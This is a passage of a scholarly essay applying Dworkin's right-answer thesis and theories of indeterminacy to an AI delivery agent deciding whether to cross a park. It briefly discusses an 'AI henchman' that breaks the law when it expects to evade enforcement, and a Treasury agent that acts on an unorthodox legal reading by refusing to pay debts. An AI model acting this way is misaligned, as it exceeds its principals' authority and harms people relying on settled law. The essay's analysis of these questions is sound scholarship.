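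Dworkin claimed only that two theories will rarely fit a developed legal system equally well, and that when they do, one will usually be morally better. These claims do not cover cases in which one theory fits better but the other is morally more attractive.

### Fit and justification on one scale

Two theories of the park ordinance passed Hercules's initial test of fit: the hazard theory, which bans machines that endanger or disturb walkers, and the access theory, which bans machines that nobody needs in order to enjoy the park. The hazard theory fits the preamble better. Suppose that the access theory is morally better. A judge who tried to put numbers on this might score each theory out of ten:

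| Theory | Fit | Justification | Result for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 8 | 5 | May cross |
| Access | 6 | 7 | Must go around |

Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight she gives to fit, which leaves 1 − *w* for justification. The overall scores are then:

- Hazard: 8*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 + 3*w*
- Access: 6*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − *w*

The hazard theory wins if *w* is more than one half, and the access theory wins if it is less. Neither the ordinance nor the two precedents give a value for *w*. The scores are arbitrary too. If the judge added up the columns, the theories would tie at thirteen, but if she marked justification out of twenty, the access theory would win by twenty to eighteen.

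John Finnis, an Australian legal philosopher who taught at Oxford, thought this problem ruled out a best answer because fit and justification are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both. In a 1987 review of *Law's Empire*, he compared Dworkin's search to looking for the English novel that is both the shortest and the most romantic. If one novel is shorter and another more romantic, nobody can say which comes closer without deciding how many pages a given amount of romance is worth.

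*Natural Law and Legal Reasoning* (Finnis, 1990) argues that a judge in a hard case should look for good answers and reject bad ones, but "should not dream of finding a best answer." Finnis thinks there are several basic goods and that reason often cannot rank the different ways of pursuing them. Reason rules out many choices as wrong, but it usually leaves more than one that is not wrong. He says this position has nothing to do with scepticism. He believes in objective human goods, including life, knowledge and friendship, and criticises Unger for denying that there are any. He also agrees with Dworkin that disagreement is only a fact about people and does not show which view is correct.

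Finnis thinks people make law partly to overcome this problem. Legislators write definitions and rules so that as many legal questions as possible have a yes-or-no answer. The city council could settle the robot's case by adding one sentence to the ordinance. The question would then have a single correct answer, even though reason had not required the council to choose it. But Finnis denies that natural reason can supply one right answer when a judge finds the sources unclear.

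J. L. Mackie, an Oxford philosopher who denied that there are objective moral values, made a related criticism in "The Third Theory of Law" (1977). He argued that if Hercules needs moral judgment to find the best theory of the law, then what the law is in a hard case depends partly on the judge's values. Dworkin could reply that moral values are objective, but that would not answer Finnis, whose objection applies even if they are.

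The small-improvement argument about polling hours supports Finnis. If the city added another sentence about safety to the preamble, the hazard theory would fit slightly better, but a judge who could not rank the two theories before might still be unable to rank them.

Dworkin thought fit and justification were related. In his view, fit matters because people have a moral claim to be treated consistently, so both tests help answer a single moral question, namely which interpretation makes the whole record best. On this view, *w* stands for how much consistency matters morally in a case like this one, which is something real even though no judge could put a number on it. This reply is coherent, but it assumes that moral reasons of different kinds can be ranked even when they are closely matched, which Finnis denies.

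Hercules can still compare some theories without a common scale. A theory that contradicts a hundred precedents for a trivial moral gain is plainly worse than one that fits them all. Incommensurability is a problem when each theory has a substantial advantage over the other, as is probably true in many hard cases.

### Uncertainty and indeterminacy

Suppose a lawyer has studied the park ordinance for a week and cannot rank the two theories. She might conclude that the law gives no answer, or only that she does not know the answer. Dworkin thought people constantly confuse these conclusions. In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), he argued that someone who finds the arguments on each side equally persuasive should be uncertain by default. Saying that the question has no answer makes a further claim about the law, which needs reasons as much as the claim that the robot may cross.

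Two examples from Dworkin's "No Right Answer?" help show the difference. One is whether Richard III murdered the princes. The other is whether a man called Charles was brave if he died without ever facing danger, which some philosophers think has no right answer. Evidence is missing in both cases, but people treat Charles differently because of a theory that a man cannot count as either brave or not brave if nothing could show which he was. Someone who rejects the theory can say that Charles had a definite character that nobody had the chance to observe.

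The philosopher David Brink makes a similar argument about meaning in the American Philosophical Association's *APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Law* (2015). Suppose an old regulation requires special handling of "toxic" substances, and scientists later discover that its drafters were wrong about which substances are toxic. Earlier and later courts may disagree about what the regulation covers, but the answer depends on biology and chemistry, whatever either court believes. The courts could not disagree unless they were talking about the same thing. Brink thinks Hart assumed that controversy makes a case indeterminate. He concludes that it does not, but adds that this does not by itself prove Dworkin right.

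Toxicity is an easy example for Brink because chemists can discover what is toxic. He treats "equal protection" in the US Constitution the same way. The Supreme Court allowed racial segregation in 1896 and rejected it in public schools in 1954, and Brink thinks the later court understood equal protection better. Most people would agree, but his argument requires a correct view of equality that judges can get right or wrong, and scientists can't establish one by experiment.

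Dworkin's distinction between doubt and indeterminacy is a good answer to anyone who infers indeterminacy from disagreement or doubt. Finnis instead gives a positive argument about the structure of value, which is the kind of argument Dworkin asked for. Dworkin can dispute it but cannot dismiss it for confusing doubt with indeterminacy.

The distinction also counts against Dworkin's thesis. If uncertainty is the default, a lawyer who cannot rank the two theories is no more justified in saying that one must be best than in saying that neither is. So Dworkin, too, needs positive support for his claim that nearly every case has a right answer. He gets some from his argument that a developed legal system contains too much detail for two theories to fit it equally well, but he needs a view about morality for the rest.

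### What more reading could settle

Lawyers could settle part of this dispute by reading more law. They could check whether courts that release people from unfair bargains follow a defensible pattern, or whether the results vary only with the decade and the party in power. In the park example, they could find out whether the city licenses motorised ice-cream carts, and what reasons the court gave for letting the wheelchair in. If many capable people tried and failed to reconcile a body of law, Altman's patchwork would become a more plausible description of it, though not a proven one. The answer may also differ between fields, so the critics could be right about contract law and wrong about inheritance.

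But no amount of reading would tell a judge whether a fairer rule about access to the park is worth a poorer fit with the preamble. The answer depends on what she thinks about moral truth:

| View of morality | When one theory fits better and another is morally more attractive |
|---|---|
| There are no objective values (Mackie) | No ranking of the two is objectively correct |
| There are several objective goods and no common measure (Finnis) | Some answers are wrong, but more than one may be acceptable |
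| Objective values support one another and form a whole (Dworkin's later view) | One answer is best, though perhaps nobody can prove it |

So someone who believes in objective morality can still reject the one-right-answer thesis. Dworkin needs the stronger view in the last row, at least when the two tests conflict.

A critic might object that a judge's moral rankings merely reflect her politics or upbringing. In 1978, Dworkin considered a version of this objection by imagining a machine that could predict from a reader's blood chemistry how she would interpret *David Copperfield*. He argued that even if the machine worked for readers but not for astronomers, readers would still have reasons to prefer one interpretation to another, because their training taught them to recognise such reasons. This seems right, since a belief can have both a cause and a good reason. But if equally well-trained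 judges reach opposite moral rankings, and their politics predicts which, their training gives little evidence that either ranking is correct.

Zipursky (2019), in *Jurisprudence in Justice for Hedgehogs*, points out that Dworkin admitted in 2011 to having long treated law and morality as separate systems. Dworkin now described law as a branch of political morality, which made the weight of past decisions a moral question. Zipursky illustrates the change with cases about escaped slaves. Dworkin had once argued that the law, properly understood, was against the slaveowner. He later accepted that the argument that the law favoured the slaveowner was powerful, but held that, if it did, judges had a stronger moral reason not to apply it.

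Zipursky thinks Dworkin went too far, because lawyers can recognise a good deal of law without a theory of how morality shapes it, just as people can recognise a butterfly without a theory of butterflies. If he is right, lawyers can agree on much of what an interpretation has to fit before they settle anything about moral truth. They would still need a moral view to decide how much poor fit to accept for the sake of a fairer rule.

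## What "probably illegal" means if there may be no right answer

An AI agent that had read the park ordinance and the two precedents might report a 40% chance that crossing the park is illegal. (Every number in the park example is invented.) If Dworkin is right, the ordinance either covers the delivery robot or does not, and the 40% is the agent's confidence that it does.

The agent's estimates are well calibrated if about four in ten of the acts it rates at 40% are illegal. That gives the number a clear meaning, even though nobody can check the calibration directly in hard cases, because the only evidence about the right answer is more legal argument.

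If the legal materials support both answers, there is no fact for the agent to be 40% confident about. The agent could still use the number, but would have to mean something else by it.

### Rulings, readings and partial wrongness

The agent could mean that there is a 40% chance a court would rule against the robot's owner. This makes sense whether or not the law has an answer, because the court would either rule that way or not. But this differs from the chance that something is illegal, because a ruling also depends on the judges' own likes and dislikes.

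The agent also has to specify whether it means the chance of losing if the case goes to court or the chance that somebody sues and wins. If the city takes only one crossing in fifty to court, the 40% falls to 0.8%. An agent that acted on the smaller figure would behave much like an AI henchman, which breaks the law when it expects to get away with it.

Alternatively, the agent could mean that 40% of the acceptable readings of the ordinance forbid the crossing. The philosopher J. Robert G. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, uses a theory of vagueness that makes this idea precise. On this theory, a vague statement can have several admissible "sharpenings", each of which makes it definitely true or definitely false. The statement is indeterminate if it is true on some sharpenings and false on others. Its degree of truth, *k*, is the share on which it is true:

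*k* = (number of sharpenings on which the statement is true) ÷ (total number of sharpenings)

If the ordinance has ten acceptable readings and four of them forbid the crossing, then *k* = 0.4. Degrees of truth follow the same mathematical rules as probabilities, but they do not measure ignorance, because someone who knew everything about the ordinance would still arrive at 0.4.

The readings are hard to count because one reading can be divided into several. Suppose one of the four that forbid the crossing bans any machine that nobody needs in order to enjoy the park. A lawyer could divide it into three, according to how badly somebody has to need the machine. Six of the twelve readings would then forbid the crossing, and *k* would rise to 0.5 without any change in the law. Williams allows readings to have unequal weights, but lawyers have no agreed way to assign those weights.

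Finally, the agent could mean that crossing is 40% as bad as a clear violation. It would then be certain of doing something slightly wrong, rather than risking something seriously wrong. Partial wrongness fits legal practice badly, because a court can reduce the fine in a borderline case but can't convict the owner of 40% of an offence. The idea is more plausible as a moral judgment, since someone might think it a little disrespectful to do what the city has arguably banned.

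| Meaning of "40%" | Requires a right answer? | What could change the number |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of belief | Yes | A better argument about what the ordinance requires |
| Chance of an adverse ruling | No | A new judge, or a city that sues more often |
| Share of acceptable readings | No | A precedent that excludes some readings, or another way of counting them |
| Partial wrongness | No | A different view of how bad a doubtful crossing is |

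### When the two agents take different routes

Suppose a violation counts as a loss of 100 and the detour around the park as a loss of 30. (This ignores harms such as a bruised ankle, which are equally bad whether or not the crossing is legal.) If *p* is the probability that crossing is illegal, the expected loss from crossing is 100*p*, so the agent should cross only if *p* is below 0.30.

One agent is sure that the law has an answer and 40% confident that the answer is "illegal". Its expected loss from crossing is 40, so it takes the detour.

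A sceptical agent agrees that, if the law has an answer, the crossing is illegal with probability 0.40. But it also gives a probability of 0.40 to the claim that the law has no answer, and assumes that in that case the robot violates nothing. It calculates:

*p* = (0.60 × 0.40) + (0.40 × 0) = 0.24

Its expected cost of crossing is 24, so it crosses. The two agents have read the same ordinance and agree about every argument for and against the robot, so they take different routes only because they disagree about legal philosophy.

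How much this matters depends on the cost of the detour:

| Cost of the detour | Cross if *p* is below | Agent sure of an answer (*p* = 0.40) | Sceptical agent (*p* = 0.24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | Detour | Detour |
| 30 | 0.30 | Detour | Cross |
| 50 | 0.50 | Cross | Cross |

The agents behave differently only when the threshold lies between 0.24 and 0.40. More generally, let *q* be the probability that the act is illegal if the law has an answer, and *n* the probability that it has none. The agents behave differently when the threshold is between (1 − *n*)*q* and *q*, a range of width *nq*.

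The gap is narrow if the sceptic has few doubts about right answers, or if the act is probably legal anyway. It also matters less when the stakes are high. If a violation counted as 10,000, the threshold would be 0.003 and both agents would take the detour. But an agent that believed the most radical critics might set *n* at 0.95. Its *p* would then be 0.02, and it would cross unless the detour counted as 2 or less.

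### Does "no answer" mean "no violation"?

The sceptical agent assumed that nobody can violate the law where the law gives no answer, which sounds reasonable because an owner should not have to pay for breaking a rule that doesn't exist. But Dworkin pointed out that a rule that whatever is not forbidden is lawful would itself supply an answer. The agents would then have an ordinary legal disagreement about whether that rule exists and applies here.

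If there is no such rule, "the crossing is legal" is no truer than "the crossing is illegal", and the agent needs another reason to count the crossing as costless. Let *v* be how bad the crossing is when the law has no answer, as a fraction of a full violation. The expected cost of crossing becomes:

100 × (0.24 + 0.40*v*)

| *v* | Expected cost of crossing | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | Cross |
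| 0.15 | 30 | Either |
| 0.40 | 40 | Detour |
| 1 | 64 | Detour |

So even a fairly small *v* can change the sceptic's route. On Hart's view, a court could later fill the gap and make the owner pay. If the chance of that is 0.40 and paying is half as bad as a clear violation, *v* is 0.20. The expected loss is then 32, and the agent takes the detour.

Partial wrongness gives *v* = 0.40 if crossing is 40% as bad as a violation. The sceptic's total is then 40, and it behaves like the agent that believes in right answers, however inconvenient the detour is. An agent that treated every unsettled act as forbidden would set *v* at 1 and be more cautious than the believer. Doubting that hard cases have right answers therefore doesn't make an agent more permissive unless it also treats unsettled acts as nearly harmless.

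Williams thinks it is a mistake to treat a share of readings as a risk. Setting *v* at 0.40 as well because four readings in ten forbid the crossing would do that.

### Alpha and the Cabinet

Williams explains why with a story adapted from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. A man called Alpha is about to enter a machine, the Cabinet, and a man called Omega will walk out. The machine disrupts Alpha's life so severely that it is indeterminate whether Omega is the same person. Alpha cares only about what happens to himself. A broker offers him an investment. If Alpha pays about $100 now, which he would otherwise spend on a party, Omega will receive thousands.

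Williams assigns these values to the outcomes:

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

If the machine gave Alpha a 50% chance of survival, he could average across each row. Investing would be worth 0 and rejecting −40, so he should invest. But if his survival is indeterminate, he already knows everything that will happen, so he has no chances to average, and Williams thinks he needs a different rule.

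Williams starts from a rule called Caprice, which permits any act that is best on at least one sharpening, so Alpha may invest or refuse. Williams then adds a further rule, Randomize, under which Alpha chooses at random, and the probability of each act equals the share of sharpenings that recommend it. If many duplicates of Alpha faced the same offer, some would invest and others would refuse.

Williams reaches this response by eliminating alternatives, and does not claim to prove that it is right. Alpha would be treating Omega as himself if he always accepted such offers, however small the prize, and as somebody else if he always refused. He could also accept only when the prize is large enough, which is close to what an agent does if it treats a doubtful act as partly wrong. But Williams thinks this policy is best understood as requiring a nonclassical theory of truth, in which truth comes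 in degrees, and many philosophers reject such theories.

He suggests in a footnote that a version of his model handles indeterminacy in law "very nicely", though he doesn't work out a legal example. The park can supply one. Suppose six acceptable readings permit the crossing and four forbid it:

| | Six readings that permit crossing | Four readings that forbid crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0 | −100 |
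| Detour | −30 | −30 |

Crossing is best on six readings and the detour is best on four, so Caprice permits both routes. Randomize has the agent cross with 60% probability. If a violation counted as −10,000 instead, the agent would still cross with the same probability, because the same route would still be best on each reading. This is a serious problem for a law-following AI, because most people would want an agent to be more careful when a doubtful act might be a grave violation than a trivial one.

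Williams's model also rules out some sensible compromises. Suppose the robot could take a path along the edge of the park, where the extra time counts as a loss of 15 and a violation would be only a fifth as serious as one from crossing. An agent that treated the 40% as a risk would choose this path, with an expected loss of 15 + (0.40 × 20) = 23. But Caprice forbids it, because crossing is best on the readings that permit crossing and the detour is best on the others.

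Williams accepts this kind of result. In his example, a patient is on the border between life and death. Expensive treatment is best if the patient is alive, and no treatment is best if the patient is dead. A cheap, mediocre treatment is a compromise that is best in neither case, and he says his model does not hedge in this way.

### Sticking to an arbitrary choice

Alpha's choice is arbitrary, but it restricts what he may do next. Suppose he invests and the broker then offers to return half the money if he cancels the contract. If Alpha were free to choose arbitrarily again, he might accept and end up $50 poorer whether or not he is Omega. Williams prevents this by ruling out every sharpening on which Alpha's earlier act was wrong. Similarly, an agent that crossed the park on Monday would have to keep to the readings that permit the robot, so it could not complain on Tuesday that a rival's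 identical robot was breaking the law.

In another puzzle, which Williams credits to the philosopher Adam Elga, the broker offers Alpha a few extra dollars to wait five minutes before deciding. Waiting seems obviously better, since he keeps all his options. But Alpha knows that if he waits, he will choose at random. If he is Omega, he should invest now instead of risking a refusal later, and if he isn't, he should refuse now instead of risking an investment. So the theory seems to imply that he shouldn't wait.

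Williams thinks waiting must be the right choice and suggests several repairs. In the most ambitious, which he calls mind-making, Alpha forms a new belief about whether he is Omega when he has to act. He has no evidence for the belief, but it guides his later choices. In a legal version, having to pick a route would lead the agent to believe that the robot is not a vehicle. That would make the agent's behaviour consistent, but it should not tell its principal that it had discovered what the ordinance means.

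Williams also distinguishes choosing at random from choosing to toss a coin. Tossing a coin is a separate act, and in Alpha's case it is worse than investing under one sharpening and worse than refusing under the other, so the theory forbids it. It isn't obvious which of these a program is doing when it draws a random number to decide whether to cross.

Sarah Moss does not accept that earlier choices bind later ones. In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, she argues that no norms of rationality essentially connect what a person thinks or does at different times. She objects to Williams's theory and proposes alternatives. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams surveyed three kinds of approach to a related moral problem and wrote that it was not yet clear which would succeed.

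The theory may apply well beyond vague words. In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams argues that choosing between conflicting values is a form of choosing under indeterminacy. Finnis's objection to Hercules is that no common scale measures both fit and moral appeal. If Williams is right, his theory covers conflicts between fit and moral appeal, and someone who accepted both the objection and the theory would have a reason not to turn such a conflict into a probability.

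### Uncertainty about the theory of law

An agent may not know whether Dworkin, Hart or someone else is right about hard cases, so it may not know how to interpret its own 40%. This is a form of normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do, or which standard is correct, even when the facts are known.

The law professor Courtney Cox examines this problem in judging in *The Uncertain Judge* (2023). The usual view, according to a Jotwell review of her work, is that a conscientious judge needs only the facts, the legal materials and a theory of adjudication. Cox considers a judge who has all three but is still unsure which theory is correct. She argues that this judge should sometimes depart from the theory she finds most plausible and do what another recommends. Cox sketches an approach based on expected utility but says she is not offering a full solution.

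Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, applies the argument to machines that decide legal disputes. She calls a complete theory of what a judge ought to do a "jurisprudence". She thinks designers would make two mistakes if they followed the "just pick" strategy of choosing the most plausible jurisprudence and building it into the machine.

Applying only the favoured legal theory can violate dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as good under every theory and better under at least one. In Cox's example, a judge is at least 51% confident in one theory, which permits a ruling for either side, and at most 49% confident in another, which permits only a ruling for the plaintiff. Both theories therefore permit a ruling for the plaintiff. But a machine that applied only the favoured theory might rule for the defendant, and so risk a mistake for no benefit.

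The same thing can happen in the park if the detour has no drawbacks. The hazard theory, which bans only machines that endanger or disturb walkers, would permit either route. The access theory, which bans machines that nobody needs in order to enjoy the park, would permit only the detour. Going around is right on both theories, so it dominates crossing, but an agent that had picked the hazard theory might cross anyway.

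The "just pick" strategy also ignores how serious each mistake would be. In another of Cox's examples, a judge is at least 90% confident in a jurisprudence that favours the defendant. If that jurisprudence is right, ruling for the plaintiff is only a minor mistake, but if the other is right, ruling for the defendant is a huge one. A judge who follows the more probable jurisprudence therefore risks the huge mistake to avoid the minor one.

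In the park example, suppose the agent is 90% confident in the hazard theory, but a violation would count as a harm of 1,000 on the access theory. The expected harm of crossing is 0.10 × 1,000 = 100, while the detour counts as 30. An agent that considers both theories therefore takes the detour, while one that has picked the hazard theory crosses.

Cox argues that designers may not know which goals they ought to give a machine, which is a separate problem from making it pursue the goals they intended. A machine with a fixed theory of law will also miss features of a case that matter only on another theory. Suppose the quickest route for a slow, quiet robot uses a ramp that the city built for wheelchair users. Using the ramp might still be harmless on the hazard theory, but it would be a worse violation on the access theory. An agent with only the hazard theory built in would have no reason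 to reconsider.

Fixing the numbers in the threshold calculation can prevent a rational response in the same way. If designers permanently set the seriousness of a violation at 100, the agent can't adjust that number when it learns that the violation would be much worse under a theory it finds somewhat plausible.

### Can an agent compare the stakes?

To calculate an expected loss, an agent needs a measure of how bad each mistake is under every theory, on a common scale. Cox acknowledges that theories of judging often don't provide this. Some may only rank the options, and those that measure the size of a mistake may use different units.

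Suppose the agent gives 0.40 to the access theory and 0.60 to the hazard theory. Under the access theory, crossing is a violation with a loss of 100. The loss of 30 for the detour is on a different scale, perhaps the value of the principal's time, and neither theory includes a rate for converting between the two scales. If one unit on the access theory's scale equals half a unit of the principal's time, the expected loss from crossing is 0.40 × 50 = 20, which is less than 30, so the agent should cross. If the units are equal, the expected loss is 40 and the agent should go around.

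The sceptical agent has the same problem when it chooses *v*, because it must compare a violation of settled law with an act on which the law has no answer. A designer can specify relative weights for both purposes, but this is a moral choice that the legal materials do not settle. The objection does not affect the argument from dominance, which requires only a ranking of the options within each theory. But that argument seldom settles a case in which the cautious option has some disadvantage.

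Some philosophers reject the whole approach. Cox cites Elizabeth Harman, who argues that moral uncertainty does not have the importance its theorists give it, and Brian Weatherson, who argues that moral recklessness is not wrong. Someone who took the same view of law would say that the agent should do what the correct theory requires, and that if it follows a mistaken theory, its uncertainty neither excuses it nor makes matters worse. This may be a reasonable way to judge the agent afterwards, but it does not help a designer who must program the agent without knowing which theory is correct.

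Cox also points out that designers could either choose one policy for thousands of deliveries or have the agent weigh the theories afresh at each park gate, and that the two methods can give conflicting results. She thinks a general policy is probably suitable for self-driving cars, which have no time to deliberate before a crash, but suggests that the point of a court may be to confront hard cases one at a time.

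The delivery agent falls between the car and Cox's judge. Like the car, it handles many similar cases, but it usually has time to consider an unusual one. Unlike Cox's judge, it can also choose a route that is lawful on every theory.

The agent can also be more open about its doubts than a judge can. Cox imagines a judge in a case about a bystander who took control of a runaway car and deliberately steered it into a cyclist to save a crowd. The judge is evenly divided between two theories that require opposite rulings, and under each theory the other's ruling is obviously wrong. Cox argues that the judge may rationally toss a coin but should not admit it in his opinion, because a ruling that rested on a coin toss would be wrong under both theories. The agent isn't issuing a ruling, so it can tell its principal that it is unsure and explain whether it doubts what the law requires or doubts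 that the law has an answer.

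## Whether an AI agent should act on its own best reading of the law

Under the own-reading approach, an AI agent studies the legal materials, decides what they require and acts on its conclusion. Dworkin's ideal judge, Hercules, does this perfectly. But an agent is more like a private citizen who has to act before a court has ruled, a position Dworkin also wrote about.

### Dworkin's three policies for doubtful law

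In "On Not Prosecuting Civil Disobedience" (*The New York Review of Books*, June 1968; reprinted in *Taking Rights Seriously*, 1977), Dworkin asked how the government should treat people who disobeyed the draft laws out of conscience. He argued that the draft laws might not be valid, because many of the moral objections to the Vietnam War were also serious constitutional arguments. He was responding to the many Americans who thought the answer was obvious because the dissenters had broken the law. Satıcı (2012), in *Hukukun Meşruiyet Sınavı*, traces this account of disobedience to Dworkin's criticism of legal positivism. If moral principles help to determine what the law is, a moral objection to a law can also be a reason to doubt its validity.

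Dworkin then considered a citizen who thinks the law allows something that other people think it forbids. She could follow one of three policies:

1. She assumes the worst and acts as though the law forbids it, while campaigning to change the law if she wants to.
2. She follows her own judgment if she thinks the case for legality is the stronger one, but stops if a court rules the other way. (Dworkin discussed a generous version in which only the highest court's ruling counts.)
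3. She follows her own judgment even after the highest court has ruled against her, though she has to take the ruling into account.

He defended the third policy, or something close to it.

Dworkin objects that the first approach would make the law worse. Courts learn from people who act on a disputed reading and then argue for it. In his view, disobedience creates opportunities to challenge laws of uncertain constitutional validity, and few such challenges would arise if everyone assumed that an unclear law forbade what they wanted to do.

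Dworkin also rejected a milder version, close to the prediction approach, in which the citizen assumes the law is against her unless she expects the courts to agree with her. He thought a citizen who will probably lose still gives the court a record and an argument to consider, and critics of the decision can use both afterwards.

The second policy doesn't account for courts changing their minds. In 1940 the US Supreme Court allowed schools to make pupils salute the flag, and in 1943 it reversed itself. In between, some people refused to salute because they thought the first decision was wrong. Dworkin did not accept that they had a duty to follow it.

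The third policy is less permissive than it sounds, because the citizen's view has to be considered and reasonable. A view that ignores precedent cannot be reasonable, since court decisions change the law. Dworkin's example is a taxpayer who thinks he owes nothing on some kind of income. If the Supreme Court rules otherwise, he should normally conclude that, because of the ruling, he now owes the tax. Dworkin thought a citizen could reasonably keep following his own view after such a ruling mainly when fundamental personal or political rights were at stake.

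Dworkin concluded that the government might do better to change the draft laws or adjust sentences than simply to prosecute. But he did not extend this leniency to people who violate the rights of others. A segregationist who blocks a schoolhouse door may sincerely believe the law allows him to, but the government still has to protect the child he is keeping out.

### Would the policies suit an agent?

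Suppose the agent at the park gate thinks the ordinance probably lets the delivery robot through. Each policy gives it an instruction:

| Policy | No court has ruled | The highest court has ruled against delivery robots |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the worst | Go around | Go around |
| Assume the worst unless a win is likely | Cross only if a court would probably agree | Go around |
| Own judgment until a court rules | Cross | Go around |
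| Own judgment even afterwards | Cross | Reconsider, and almost certainly go around |

Dworkin's second and third policies differ only after a court has ruled. Even then, they would rarely require different actions from the robot, because a parcel's route doesn't affect anyone's fundamental rights. Before a court rules, an agent therefore has to choose mainly between assuming the worst and trusting its own judgment.

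Dworkin's standard for trusting one's own judgment is also fairly low. A citizen may act if she thinks the case for legality is stronger than the case against it, even if she puts the chance of illegality at 40%. In the earlier calculation, an agent with the same doubts took the detour, because a 40% chance of losing 100 through a violation was worse than a certain loss of 30. Dworkin distinguished what a citizen may properly do from what is prudent, and would probably have treated this calculation as a matter of prudence. But the loss of 100 included how bad it is to break the law, as well as any fine, so a designer who cares about legality for its own sake has a reason to set a stricter standard than Dworkin's.

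Conscience matters in Dworkin's essay because he thought that conscientious dissenters had better motives than people who break the law out of greed, and that society loses something when it jails some of its most loyal citizens. Neither reason applies to a delivery agent, whose designers can send it around the park without forcing anyone to betray a conviction.

The agent's principal may have a conscience. A pacifist might ask an agent to help her withhold the part of her taxes that pays for weapons, on the ground that the constitution protects her refusal. If the agent helped, it would be acting on her reading of the law instead of its own. If it accepted every reading that a principal sincerely held, it would also have to accept readings that people had come to believe because they were convenient. A government department has even less claim to such deference, since it has no conscience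 that could suffer if an agent refused its orders.

Dworkin's other reason, that disobedience helps the law develop, applies better to an agent. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve. If every delivery agent assumes that the law bars robots from the park, robots will stay out indefinitely even though no legislator or court has decided that they should.

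However, a test case needs only one crossing, provided the city knows about it and can contest it. Repeated unreported crossings would not help a court. Dworkin's dissenters also chose to risk punishment themselves, whereas the robot's owner would pay the fine for the agent's choice. The owner may not even need to break the law, if she can ask a court to declare in advance that the robot may cross. So the development of the law is a good reason for an agent to help with an open challenge that its principal has agreed to, but a much weaker reason for it to act on its own reading every day.

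### The case for reasoning like Hercules

Caputo, in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that judges and AI models face the same kind of problem. A judge extends patterns in past decisions to a new case, much as a language model extends patterns in its training data to a new prompt, completing "Once upon a" with "time". Sometimes the patterns support more than one answer, as in Caputo's legal example, *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, an English case about emotional harm that Dworkin discussed in *Law's Empire*. A judge then turns to considerations such as justice or policy. AI developers do something similar when they train a model to prefer helpful or fair answers to merely probable ones, which is part of what they call alignment.

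The comparison is helpful, but a precedent matters because a court had the authority to decide the case, while much of the training data was written by people with no legal authority. A pattern in that data may show only what people tend to write. An agent that acts on the law needs a method that treats an appeal court's judgment differently from a popular misconception. Hercules's test of fit does this because it compares a theory only with the legal record.

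*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of using law in the design of AI systems. One is to have a system follow the content of the law. Another is to have it use lawyers' methods of interpretation, including when it applies rules its developer wrote. Anthropic, for example, has trained its Claude models on a written "constitution" of principles. Kolt and colleagues say that the original version contained conflicting values and gave little guidance on reconciling them, though a later version tries to do better. They add that developers may illustrate a principle such as "uphold fairness" with only a few short scenarios, whereas courts have worked out the meaning of legal rules over thousands of disputes.

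The survey describes several methods that an AI system might borrow, including reasoning by analogy from past cases, using the canons that courts apply to statutes, and following Dworkin in interpreting rules in the light of general moral principles. A study by He and colleagues, which the survey cites, tried the canons on ambiguous principles in an AI constitution. Kolt and colleagues think AI systems cannot yet do the moral reasoning that Dworkin's method requires, but may be able to contribute to it in time. They deliberately leave the dispute between Dworkin and his opponents unresolved.

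Dworkin's method, even applied imperfectly, makes it harder for an agent to accept whichever argument suits its principal. A principal who wants the robot to cross can always supply an argument for crossing. An agent that reasons like Hercules cannot adopt that argument unless it fits a theory that also explains the wheelchair and e-scooter rulings, and the agent must apply the same theory when a competitor's robot is at the gate.

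The method also produces a theory that other people can check. For example, they can check against the two precedents whether the ordinance bans only machines that endanger or disturb walkers. Kolt and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning often doesn't reveal why it produced an answer. A lawyer can check whether the theory fits the record without knowing how the agent arrived at it, so this problem matters more for predicting whether the agent will follow the same theory later.

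Much of this argument concerns how an agent should reach a conclusion, but a good method for that may still be a poor basis for action. When a developer wrote the rules, it can correct an interpretation it dislikes. Anthropic, for example, can rewrite its constitution or retrain the model. But an agent that interprets a park ordinance is interpreting somebody else's rules, and courts already have the job of settling what they mean.

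Dworkin's method may also weaken one of the main reasons for having an agent follow the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, summarise the case for designing agents to follow law instead of broader moral principles. Democratic institutions make the law, its sources are well known, its prohibitions are usually more precise, and it has procedures for settling disputes. But when two theories fit the record about equally well, Hercules chooses between them on moral grounds. A language model that did the same would rely on moral views acquired in training, mostly under the direction of a private company. Caputo asks whose values should apply if values have a role in these decisions.

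Dworkin replies that sceptical judges rely on their own convictions too, which is a good answer when somebody has to decide the case. But the agent can often choose an option whose legality nobody disputes, and then it does not have to decide between the two moral views of the park.

### Unorthodox conclusions

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent relying on its own reading of the law might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and threaten the stability of the legal order by acting on them.

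Paper money illustrates the worry about an AI agent acting on its own reading of the law. Some legal scholars have argued that the original meaning of the US Constitution does not let the federal government make paper money legal tender. The Supreme Court upheld the practice in the nineteenth century, and the economy has long depended on it. A scholar who accepts the argument can publish an article and still use dollars, but a Treasury agent that accepted it might refuse to pay the government's debts.

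An agent that disagrees with nearly every lawyer has probably made a mistake, but the worry remains even if it hasn't. If the scholars are right about the original meaning, and original meaning is the correct test, millions of people have still made contracts on the assumption that the money is valid. An agent that suddenly acted on the correct reading would upset their plans. So someone can accept that there is a right answer, and that the agent has found it, and still object to the agent acting on it.

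Dworkin could say that an agent with such conclusions imitates Hercules poorly. The test of fit gives weight to past decisions, and Dworkin's taxpayer gives way to a contrary Supreme Court ruling in nearly every case. But Hercules can dismiss past decisions as mistakes, and the legal materials do not settle exactly how many. An agent that used this power freely could reach almost any unorthodox result.

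A designer could let the agent use the power when it gives advice but not when it acts. The agent would then follow a higher court's ruling but could still tell its principal that it thinks the ruling was wrong. That would solve most of the paper-money problem, but it would not help where no court has ruled and an unorthodox reading contradicts only the general opinion of lawyers. Having the agent refuse whenever it suspects illegality is not enough either, because the Treasury agent does its damage by refusing.

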